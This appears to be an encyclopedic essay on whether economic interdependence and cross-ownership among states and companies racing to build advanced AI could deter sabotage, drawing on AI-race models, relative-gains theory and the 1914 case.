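# Economic Interdependence and Cross-Ownership Among AI Rivals as a Deterrent to Sabotage

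## How a stake in a rival is supposed to prevent sabotage

One proposal for discouraging sabotage is to make the states and companies competing to build advanced AI economically interdependent, so that each would lose money by damaging another's projects. Rivals could share data centres, rely on supplies that neither side can replace, or enter into cross-ownership, in which they hold shares in one another or in a common enterprise and so profit from one another's success. The reasoning borrows from a much older theory, the commercial peace, which holds that economic ties make war between states less likely.

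Sabotage here means deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, by cyberattack, physical attack or interference with its supplies. There are few such projects, and each depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The largest data centres are visible from satellites. A competitor that is behind can therefore try to slow the leader down instead of speeding up its own work.

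### Why a rival might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects. A state that tries on its own to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lose control of the system and endanger every other state as well as itself. If it kept control, it might gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. Rival governments have reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expect. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

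They also describe a ladder of attacks that begins with espionage and moves on to insiders or hackers quietly spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles, and finally to wider hostilities. An attacker could plausibly deny responsibility for attacks on the lower rungs because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

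In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney split the deterrence argument into three premises, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He put about 70 percent on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America got there alone, 60 percent on China then mounting attacks that set American AI back at least six months, and 60 percent on America then backing down. Their product is about 25 percent for the whole theory. The first two premises give 42 percent, which is more relevant here because a shareholding would have to prevent the attack itself. Delaney's main reasons for doubt are that China would fear escalation and might expect to catch up by copying.

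In October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres, as Connor Martin recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Because the two countries were already at war, the attack is better evidence that data centres are exposed than that a state at peace would strike first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an American proposal to consider striking Chinese data centres before China reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

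A peace that rests on the threat of sabotage may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles remains.

### Investment as the alternative

Early proposals for joint ownership or oversight of AI concerned racing more than sabotage. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a technical paper on AI that serves several parties at once, presents a jointly owned system as a way for two nations to avoid an arms race, provided they can agree on what the system should do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues for systems that several companies or governments can oversee together, since a party with some control over the first powerful system has less need to build its own. Karnofsky (2022) introduced equity in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*.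 He imagined a leading lab called Magma and suggested that it might make deals with other labs, including one that gave them shares in Magma and so a reason to cooperate.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, extended the idea to states. In his main example, a publicly traded American company develops AGI, and anyone may buy shares, including the governments of strategic rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. Different classes of share carry different numbers of votes, from one to a thousand in his illustration. This separates cash-flow rights (the claim on profits) from control rights (the power over decisions). A government that stayed outside an agreed framework for responsible AI could still own a claim on part of the profits, but would have very little say in the company's decisions.

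Bostrom argued that a national project shuts foreigners out, leaving them to compete as hard as they can or try to sabotage it, whereas a company with open shares lets them invest. He also expected politicians and wealthy families who own shares to have a personal reason to oppose hostile acts against the company. The argument depends on investors trusting the host government not to take their shares, and he proposed several protections to secure that trust.

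He wrote that, as things stand, even the share of profits and votes his model offers would not make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects slightly smaller or less urgent. He thought the offer could be enough to persuade them if everyone came to see the race itself as extremely dangerous.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe governments that fear for their survival, but Bostrom offers those governments a share of the profits. A state that expects to lose its independence to an AI company's home country is unlikely to accept dividends as compensation. Many states also care about how much they gain relative to a rival, and a 20 percent holding leaves the other side with most of the rest. The proposal looks more plausible when a potential attacker doubts that the leader's project is a mortal threat or that an attack would work, because the prospect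 of a large financial loss could then be enough to deter it.

A stake in a rival has one advantage over the threat of retaliation. A victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked, but a shareholder who secretly cripples the company loses money even if nobody finds out.

### Three kinds of tie

Equity, shared compute and supply dependence expose different people to different losses, and on different schedules.

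If the attacker's stake is equity, it loses value as soon as the market learns that the project has failed, even though the profits behind the share price would have arrived over years. The loss falls on the owner of the shares, which may be a state fund, a pension scheme or a private investor, and which may have no say when officials approve a cyberattack. The company's home government can also end the tie with little harm to itself. It can order the owner to sell (forced divestment), which leaves the owner with no stake to protect, or stop the owner from using or moving the shares (an asset freeze), which leaves only the hope of getting them back.

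Shared compute makes the attacker's loss immediate. If two rivals train models in the same data centre, a missile or a power failure stops both on the same day, and the attacker loses time, which may matter more than money in a race. This protection lasts only while the attacker cannot move its work elsewhere, and it covers only attacks on the building as a whole, since a hacker can corrupt one tenant's training run without touching the other's. Sharing also does not restrain outsiders, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to impose costs on rivals. The host country could also seize the building, which Bostrom counted among the last resorts of foreign governments if America broke its promises.

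When a supplier stops deliveries to a rival, it loses revenue at once, while the customer can carry on until its stocks run out. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the harm after that depends on the cost of switching, inventories, and how long it takes to approve a substitute and build new capacity. Even if another chip is available, the customer may have to rewrite its software and retrain its engineers. Supply dependence discourages sabotage by both sides, since a state loses the product if it wrecks its supplier's factory and loses orders if it wrecks its customer's data centre. But a customer that expects trouble starts to stockpile and build new capacity, so the dependence weakens as relations get worse.

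### What the commercial peace adds

Theorists of the commercial peace have offered four mechanisms by which trade might prevent war. War interrupts business, and the lost income adds to the cost of fighting. People who would lose that income, such as exporters and bankers, lobby their governments for restraint. A government that knowingly harms its own trade or scares off its own investors sends a costly signal of resolve, which can lead the other side to settle without fighting. Finally, conquest is less profitable when a state can buy what it wants, or when the wealth it wants consists of skills and capital that would leave before an invasion.

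Proposals for AI stakes rely mostly on the cost of lost business, which may be the weakest of the four mechanisms. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) explained why with a simple bargaining example. Two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side $20, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to either side. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. They may still fight if one side is unsure of the other's costs, suspects a bluff and demands too much.

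Suppose war would also cost each side $10 in lost trade. Fighting would then be worth only $20, so both sides would accept more splits. But each side also knows the other has more to lose, so it can demand more. The uncertainty that caused the fight remains. Gartzke and his co-authors concluded that lost business may occasionally deter minor contests but will usually fail to prevent military disputes, and that economic ties help mainly by giving states a peaceful way to signal resolve.

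Their statistics give some support to the case for cross-ownership. Measures of financial and monetary ties were typically significant predictors of peace, while the standard measures of trade were marginal or insignificant. But these results concern militarised disputes, and a quiet cyberattack on a training run looks more like a non-military conflict. The same article cites work by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo in which pairs of liberal states had fewer military conflicts and more non-military ones. Signalling also fits sabotage poorly, because a government could publicly sell its shares as a warning, but a saboteur who wants surprise would avoid doing so.

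### Mutual hostages

The exchange of hostages is a narrower idea than the commercial peace, and it fits the proposal better. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, discussed this ancient way of securing a promise. He saw the nuclear balance as a modern version, because each side's population lay within the other's reach. Oliver Williamson, an economist of firms and contracts, applied the idea to business in 1983. A supplier hesitates to build a specialised plant for a single customer, because the customer might later leave. The supplier can build the plant if the customer puts up something valuable that it would forfeit by leaving.

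Mutual hostages here are assets that each side leaves within the other's reach, so that both lose if either attacks. Chinese money in an American AI company would be a hostage in American hands. The arrangement is mutual only if American assets of comparable value are within China's reach.

Williamson also recognized that a holder may be tempted to keep a hostage. In his example, a king with two daughters he loves equally does better to send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. Shares in a leading AI company and data centers full of scarce chips don't meet this standard, because the holder would value them too.

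Patell and Guest (2026) asked in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One method is to pledge future pay-offs as collateral, but they note that if AI brings enormous growth, a sum that looks huge today may look trivial by the time the promise matters. Equity partly avoids this problem, since a 10 percent stake grows with the company. But a state with overwhelming power could still decline to honour the shares.

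### Success and safe success

A shareholder has a reason to leave the rival's project intact, but may also want it to finish quickly, which can conflict with safety.

Some models assume the conflict away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on an earlier model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to study what happens when the winner shares its gains. With *n* equally placed competitors, each one's expected payoff is

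(1/*n*) × *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × *S*,

where *S* is the expected probability that the winner avoids disaster and *e* is enmity, a measure of how bad a competitor thinks a rival's victory is. At *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as disaster, and at *e* = 0 it is as good as winning. Since *S* multiplies both terms, nobody in this model profits from an unsafe victory.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs going through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three, but a lab that finishes earlier gets its profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the odds of winning do not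 depend on speed, which in expected money is the same as giving each lab an equal share of the prize, the period lengthens to 55 months and the risk falls to 12 percent. A common speed limit, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, gives 69 months and 6 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, and the benefit shrinks when the assumed danger is lower, but the result still favours sharing. The gap between 12 and 6 percent remains because each lab still counts only its own part of the danger its speed creates. Even the joint optimum includes some risk for the sake of earlier profits, and it excludes losses to people who own no part of the labs. An investor with a small holding in one lab is even further from the pooled case, because it gains when that lab beats the others.

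A shared loss does not guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-maximising firms in which a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low enough, the only equilibrium is for both to keep racing.

A government that expects a rival to lose control of its AI also expects its own shares in the rival's project to become worthless. Those shares therefore give it almost no reason to hold back, and it may attack the project for the sake of safety.

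### Three tests for the cases

Most of the evidence on whether such ties restrain anyone comes from older industries and from crises that did not involve AI. Three questions make the cases comparable.

Whether the tie was large enough depends on how the attacker's loss compares with what it hoped to gain or avoid by attacking. Even a loss of billions can be small by comparison.

A stake in a rival may not deter sabotage if the people who decide on the attack don't bear the loss. A country's investors may lose heavily while its leaders lose nothing, or even gain support at home.

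An economic tie can deter an attack only if it is still in place when a rival decides whether to attack. By then, one side may have sold its holding, found another supplier or frozen the other's assets.

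## How large a stake would have to be

A company that owns shares in a rival loses some of its own wealth if it sabotages the rival's project. Simple algebra shows how large its stake would have to be for that loss to outweigh the gain from sabotage. The numbers in this example are invented.

Two rivals, A and B, each run an AI project. Each owns a share *s* of the other's project and keeps the remaining 1 − *s* of its own. If A sabotages B, the profits of A's project rise by *g* and those of B's project fall by *D*. A keeps only part of the gain, because B owns some of A's project, and A also bears part of B's loss. A's income therefore changes by

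(1 − *s*) × *g* − *s* × *D*,

and B's by

*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *D*.

A may also care about relative gains, meaning how far it comes out ahead of B. Suppose it values its own income minus *r* times B's. At *r* = 0 it is indifferent to how B does. At *r* = 1 only the gap between them matters, and A would gladly lose $1 billion to make B lose $2 billion. Subtracting *r* times the second expression from the first gives the total benefit of sabotage to A:

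(*g* + *rD*) − *s* × (1 + *r*) × (*g* + *D*).

A has no reason to attack when this is zero or less, which means

*s* ≥ (*g* + *rD*) / ((1 + *r*)(*g* + *D*)).

Suppose that A's sabotage of B would earn A's project $20 billion and cost B's project $100 billion. If A cares only about its own income, it must own about 17 percent of B's project to be deterred. At *r* = 0.5 it must own about 39 percent, and at *r* = 1 it must own 50 percent. At that level each side owns half of both projects, so their incomes are always equal and sabotage cannot put either one ahead.

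The 17 percent figure depends on sabotage destroying five times as much profit as it brings the attacker. In a race where the winner takes nearly the whole market, B's lost customers may move to A. If *g* equals *D*, the threshold is 50 percent for any value of *r*.

A also has to believe that its shares will pay out. If there is only an even chance that the two sides honour each other's stakes, every threshold doubles, to 33, 78 and 100 percent. With stakes above 50 percent, each side would own more of its rival's project than of its own, which neither government is likely to accept.

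A smaller stake is enough to deter an attack that has other costs. If A expected retaliation to cost it $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 17 percent to about 8 percent, although an attacker that expects to stay anonymous can ignore this cost. A modest stake is therefore most useful when an attack would be barely worthwhile without it.

### Gains that pay no dividend

B's shares in A's project entitle it to part of A's extra profit, which makes sabotage less rewarding for A. They give B no part of a military advantage. If A's gain is an advantage that it values at *G*, and its own profits don't change, the condition becomes

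*s* ≥ (*G* + *rD*) / ((1 + *r*) × *D*).

With *G* at $20 billion, A needs a stake of 20 percent at *r* = 0, 47 percent at *r* = 0.5 and 60 percent at *r* = 1. Once *G* exceeds *D*, no stake is enough, because even an attacker that owned all of B's project would lose only *D*. If neither side would sell more than half of its project, a stake can offset a military gain of at most half of *D* when *r* = 0, a quarter of *D* when *r* = 0.5, and nothing when *r* = 1.

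For a government, *G* includes any danger it avoids by stopping B, so a state that fears for its survival would put *G* far above the value of any share portfolio.

The second formula also covers ordinary profits when only A holds shares, because A then keeps all of *g*. A foreign government that bought shares in Bostrom's American company would be in this position. His suggested cap of 20 percent per country happens to equal the threshold for a state with *r* = 0 that would gain $20 billion by destroying $100 billion. That leaves no margin for a larger gain, doubt about payment, or any interest in coming out ahead. A state with a 20 percent holding and an *r* above 0.25 would attack even if sabotage earned it nothing, to make the other side poorer.

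### Whether rivals care who comes out ahead

The stake needed therefore depends heavily on *r*, and political scientists argued for several years over how large it is. In 1988 Joseph Grieco defended the realist position, which holds that states must look after their own security because no world government protects them. A state may turn down a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more, since the partner might later become an enemy. Grieco wrote a state's payoff as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's and *k* measures how much it minds the gap. This amounts to valuing its own gain minus *k*/(1 + *k*) times its partner's, so *r* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A state that minds a one-dollar gap as much as losing a dollar has *k* = 1, or *r* = 0.5, and would need the 39 percent stake in the first example.

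Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less when there are more competitors. A state with several rivals gains little by harming one of them if it also harms itself, because the others move ahead of both. If A compares itself with the average of three rivals, including B, it gives B's income only a third of the weight it would if B were its only rival, and at *r* = 1 the first threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent. The other two rivals might also pick up some of B's customers without paying for the attack.

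*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traced concern about relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a preference. In its model, states want only to do well for themselves. If war would do little enough damage to be tempting, a partner can use its extra wealth to attack, so a relative loss today becomes an absolute loss later and cooperation breaks down. The same states accept unequal gains when war would be too damaging to be worth fighting. On this view, *r* depends largely on whether either side could turn its gains into force.

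In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) disagreed about what the two models had left out. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had ignored other reasons why states worry about gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof, which did not rely on the disputed assumptions, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, added that where there are several powers and alliances shift, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting economic ties. He also warned that economic conflict can make a threat worse.

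Both replies to Grieco are much weaker if the AI race is between America and China. Snidal's result is no reassurance when there are only two competitors. Powell's model also supports Grieco's concern here, because the gains from advanced AI could readily become military strength. Bostrom expects AI to help with planning, weapons research and cyber operations, and thinks that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably create a military gap too. Grieco's description therefore fits this race better than it fits most trade, and the thresholds for *r* = 0.5 or above are more realistic. But Liberman's warning still applies, because America could deepen China's fears by refusing to sell it any shares.

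Concern for relative gains should be weaker among American AI companies than among states, because there are several companies, none can invade another, and courts can enforce their contracts. However, the 50 percent threshold still applies to a company that expects to take over its rival's customers.

Even a very large prize would not stop rivals from caring about rank. Bostrom notes that in a future so rich that a tiny share would satisfy almost any material want, many people and states would still want more than others have. Extra dividends would then matter little to a government, but its rank could matter as much as before. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues more generally that the division of a good is always relative, however much goodwill an agreement brings. Two countries cannot both have military superiority, even if both receive larger dividends.

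A growing lead also weakens the leader's promise to pay. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, considers a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race. Once the laggard is too far behind to compete, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. The same reasoning applies to dividends unless something other than the laggard's threat to race protects them.

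Stafford and Trager propose instead that the leader share some of its discoveries while the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The laggard then keeps up well enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Access to technology may therefore be a more reliable incentive than profits, although it also strengthens a possible enemy.

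### Sharing the prize in a race

In models of AI races, a stake could also help by changing how much risk competitors are willing to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in *Racing to the Precipice* between several teams, each with a certain capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will avoid disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

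When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If the leader's safety level is *x* and its lead in capability is *L*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *x* − *L* to overtake it, which would make winning worth about *x* − *L*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *x* to the second team, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore does not try to overtake as long as *x* is no more than *L*/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at *L*/*e*, or at full safety if *L* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.30, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

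Lower enmity lets the leader be more careful. Armstrong and his co-authors' formula gives an average risk of disaster of 67 percent at enmity 1 and 42 percent at enmity 0.5 for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that competitors could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects. They left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. A government that feels this way about its rival would be among the most likely to attack.

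In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack had the competitors agree in advance that the winner would donate part of its prize to good causes. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how bad a competitor thinks those donations are compared with disaster, so at *d* = 0.5 it values a donated dollar at half of one it keeps. If the winner gives away a fraction *t* of the prize, the competitors behave as if their enmity were

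*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*).

If the teams in the race with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.3 pledge 40 percent of the prize with a donation enmity of 0.5, effective enmity falls to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the winner's safety rises from 0.30 to 0.3/0.75 = 0.40. The pledge reduces the prize's value to the winner to 0.8, but the winner's expected payoff still rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32.

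The leader in this example would gain more from a larger pledge. It does best by pledging about 82 percent, the smallest share that makes full safety possible, which raises its expected payoff to 0.59. A leader that could be fully safe without a pledge has no such reason to share, since a pledge would only cost it money. A company with a large lead may therefore be unwilling to offer a stake just when its rivals most want one.

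Shares held by the losing team should raise safety more than donations of the same size, because the loser values its dividends in full. Suppose the loser owns 20 percent of the winner's project and enmity is again 1, so a rival's remaining profits are worth nothing to it. Overtaking the leader is then worth 0.8 × (*x* − 0.3) to the second team, and losing is worth 0.2 × *x*. These are equal at *x* = 0.40, so a stake the size of Bostrom's cap raises safety as much as the 40 percent pledge. A 40 percent stake would raise safety to 0.90.

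These models concern safety precautions, and no team in them can sabotage another. Lower enmity should also make an attack less attractive, because the attacker would expect to benefit from the victory it was spoiling. An attack that only partly succeeds could reduce safety by narrowing the lead. In the models, when the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 1, the winner's safety falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

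Shareholders usually learn something about the company they own, and in this model that knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

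### When rivals would slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh found that openness helps once competitors can respond to each other during the race. In their model, two firms each continually choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *v* in between. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *β*.

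Mutual restraint, which they call pacing, means that a leader close enough to the safety line waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. Whether this can last depends on the danger of racing, *h*. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make a race as costly to the firms as the changing risk they actually face. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, and concentrated on plans that depend only on the current state of the race. They found two cutoffs:

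- If *h* is below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and two firms level with safety research cannot keep pacing for good.
- If *h* lies between that value and (1 − *v*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *v*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, a firm earns more from racing than from permanent pacing, whatever its rival does, so it would break any agreement. Above 1, the danger is so great that a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down.

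In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, *h* is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if they paced together. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

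Cross-ownership would probably help most in this middle range, where the two firms earn more if both pace, so investors with large stakes in both would have reason to press them to do so. Where the danger is low, the firms earn more if both race, and even complete sharing of profits would give the owners no reason to slow down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it releases them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *v*) times the delay before its rival notices, so with *v* = 0.5 and a delay of one unit of time, it gets half a unit ahead. Pacing can survive any delay when the danger *h* is at or above the upper cutoff, but if *h* is above the lower cutoff and never reaches the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the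 delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. An investor with the right to inspect a rival's unreleased systems might serve the same purpose.

They think their results might also apply to competition between America and China. But the firms in their model can choose only how fast to develop, and cannot damage each other's projects. Sabotage would let a firm slow its rival without slowing itself, and setting back the leader would also reduce the risk of disaster for both. A shared fear of catastrophe could therefore persuade two rivals to slow down and still leave each with a reason to attack the other.

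## The trading powers that went to war in 1914

The First World War is the standard case against the theory that trade discourages war. Britain, Germany, France and Russia traded heavily, lent to one another and invested in one another's industries, yet they went to war in August 1914. If the prospect of losing that trade and investment did not deter their governments from war, owning shares in a rival's AI project might not deter a government from sabotaging it. Political scientists disagree about how much the case proves, partly because the war started in the Balkans, where there was much less trade to lose.

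### Trade and finance before the war

In the years before 1914, foreign trade was equal to about 38 percent of Germany's national product, 52 percent of Britain's and 54 percent of France's. These figures appear in Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, a draft of an article that the two political scientists published the following year. They also calculated how much of each country's trade in 1913 was with each of the others:

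| Countries A and B | Share of A's trade that was with B | Share of B's trade that was with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany and Russia | 14% | 45% |
| Britain and Germany | 10% | 12% |
| France and Germany | 12% | 7% |
| Britain and France | 7% | 14% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9% | 37% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4% | 3% |

Germany did about 32 percent of its trade with Russia, Britain and France, the three great powers it was about to fight. That trade was worth roughly 12 percent of Germany's national product and was more than three times its trade with Austria-Hungary, its main ally. Russia had even more to lose, since nearly half its trade was with Germany.

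Some of the ties were in strategic industries. German money paid for iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey, and British and German shareholders jointly owned an explosives trust. Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on Silesian coal, and six German factories in Russia made 80 percent of Russia's chemicals, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of William Mulligan's history *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*. But most of these interests were private, so the first to lose money in a war would be merchants, bankers and investors, not the ministers and generals who decided whether to fight.

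### What Norman Angell argued

The English journalist Norman Angell gave the best-known account of what such ties meant for war. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he argued that conquest no longer made the victor richer. A modern country's wealth depends on credit, contracts and the work of its people, so a conqueror who tried to seize it would destroy much of it. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to Germany's own banks. And a victor that left private property alone would not make its own citizens any richer.

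Angell thought war was futile, though people often say he thought it had become impossible. He wrote the book because he feared that governments still believed war was profitable and might start one for that reason, so the outbreak of war four years later does not refute him.

His argument applies less well to sabotage than to conquest. A conqueror has a reason to stop if the thing it wants to own would lose its value, but a saboteur is trying to destroy that value.

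### Bankers and ministers in the July crisis

A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia. Germany, which had promised to support Austria-Hungary, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, then invaded Belgium. Britain and the other great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and Britain entered the war on 4 August.

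London provides the clearest record of economic interests at work in the crisis. In the week beginning 27 July, the foreign exchange and discount markets of the City of London, Britain's financial centre, broke down. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed shut for five months, as Oxford University Press recounts. The government was slow to anticipate this. In Hansard's *HC Deb 29 July 1914 vol 65 cc1323-4* (1914), from the official record of Parliament, the finance minister, David Lloyd George, says that nothing in the financial situation called for a meeting of bankers. By 1 August the Bank of England had raised its interest rate from 3 to 10 percent.

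*Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*, edited by Young, is a record of Cabinet discussions kept by the minister for the colonies. Harcourt wanted Britain to stay out of the war, and on 27 July he counted 11 ministers on his side, including himself. At the prime minister's request, Lloyd George asked bankers and manufacturers for their views. On 31 July the Cabinet heard that the Governor of the Bank of England and the whole City were "aghast" at the prospect of Britain being dragged in. Businessmen in the north expected mills, mines and shipping to stop, and one predicted that "England will be in revolution in a week". Harcourt wrote that he now felt this Cabinet would never join the war.

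Two days later he and Lloyd George told the prime minister that eight to ten ministers would not support going to war merely because German troops crossed Belgium. But at the Cabinet meeting that followed, Harcourt agreed that Britain should promise to keep the German fleet from attacking the French coast, because he thought a German foothold on the Channel would threaten Britain. Germany then demanded passage through Belgium, and Belgium refused. Most of the ministers who had opposed the war gave way, and only two left the government.

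Harcourt had reason to emphasize the City's alarm, since it supported his own position. But he wrote during the crisis, and he also recorded how he and his colleagues came to support war. Like Nvidia in its campaign to keep selling chips to China, the City could lobby the government but could not make the decision.

Its warning was also weak as a deterrent, because a loss deters a government only if holding back would avoid it, and most of the damage would come from a war on the Continent whatever Britain did. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament on 3 August, in a passage that The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* reprints, that countries fighting for their lives could not keep up their trade with Britain, whether or not Britain joined the war.

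The government also protected businesses from some of the losses. As Young explains in his notes to the journal, it postponed payment of certain debts, which eased the pressure on City firms facing insolvency. It promised to cover 80 percent of insured shipping losses from the war, and it issued small banknotes. When the banks reopened on 7 August, there was no run on them. A government planning to sabotage a foreign AI company could similarly compensate its own investors and so quieten the people with the most reason to object.

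### A war that began where trade was thin

Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argued in *Trading on Preconceptions* that economic interdependence did not really fail in 1914, because the war began between two countries that had little of it. They compared disputes among the heavily trading powers with those in the Balkans from 1871 onwards. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and over East Africa in 1898. Germany and France had crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and in 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats by mistake. All of these disputes ended peacefully. In and around the Balkans, where the countries traded little with one another, there were at least six wars between 1876 and 1913.

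The 1911 Morocco crisis is the best evidence that financial ties sometimes deterred war. Germany backed down after French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell heavily, and German financiers called for calm. But the historian L. C. F. Turner, whose account Gartzke and Lupu use, gave two other reasons for the retreat: the German navy was too weak to take on France backed by Britain, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had much interest in Morocco.

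On their account, alliances spread the Balkan quarrel to the rest of Europe. Germany and Russia each supported an ally that had less trade to lose from a war. Russia gave way when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, and both patrons held back in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Each retreat gave the side that had stood firm more reason to do so again and made it harder for the other side to give way a second time. In 1914 Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support, hoping to frighten Russia off, while Russia thought a show of strength would make Germany and Austria-Hungary relent.

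Trade may have made this miscalculation more likely. Both sides knew a general war would be ruinous, so each expected the other to back down first. German leaders also assumed that Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its trade. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer describe this problem in their bargaining example, where a state demands more because it knows its opponent has more to lose.

The behavior of other countries gives the theory some support. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all traded heavily and stayed neutral throughout the war. Gartzke and Lupu think only Italy, among the European states that joined after August 1914, may have been significantly interdependent. However, small countries next to large armies had good reasons to stay neutral that were unrelated to trade.

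The comparison with the Balkans is weaker than it looks. The Ottoman Empire was collapsing there, and several new states claimed the same land, so there was more to fight about. Hostility was also part of the reason Austria-Hungary and Serbia traded little in 1914. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for its closer ties with France and Bulgaria, and Serbia found other customers.

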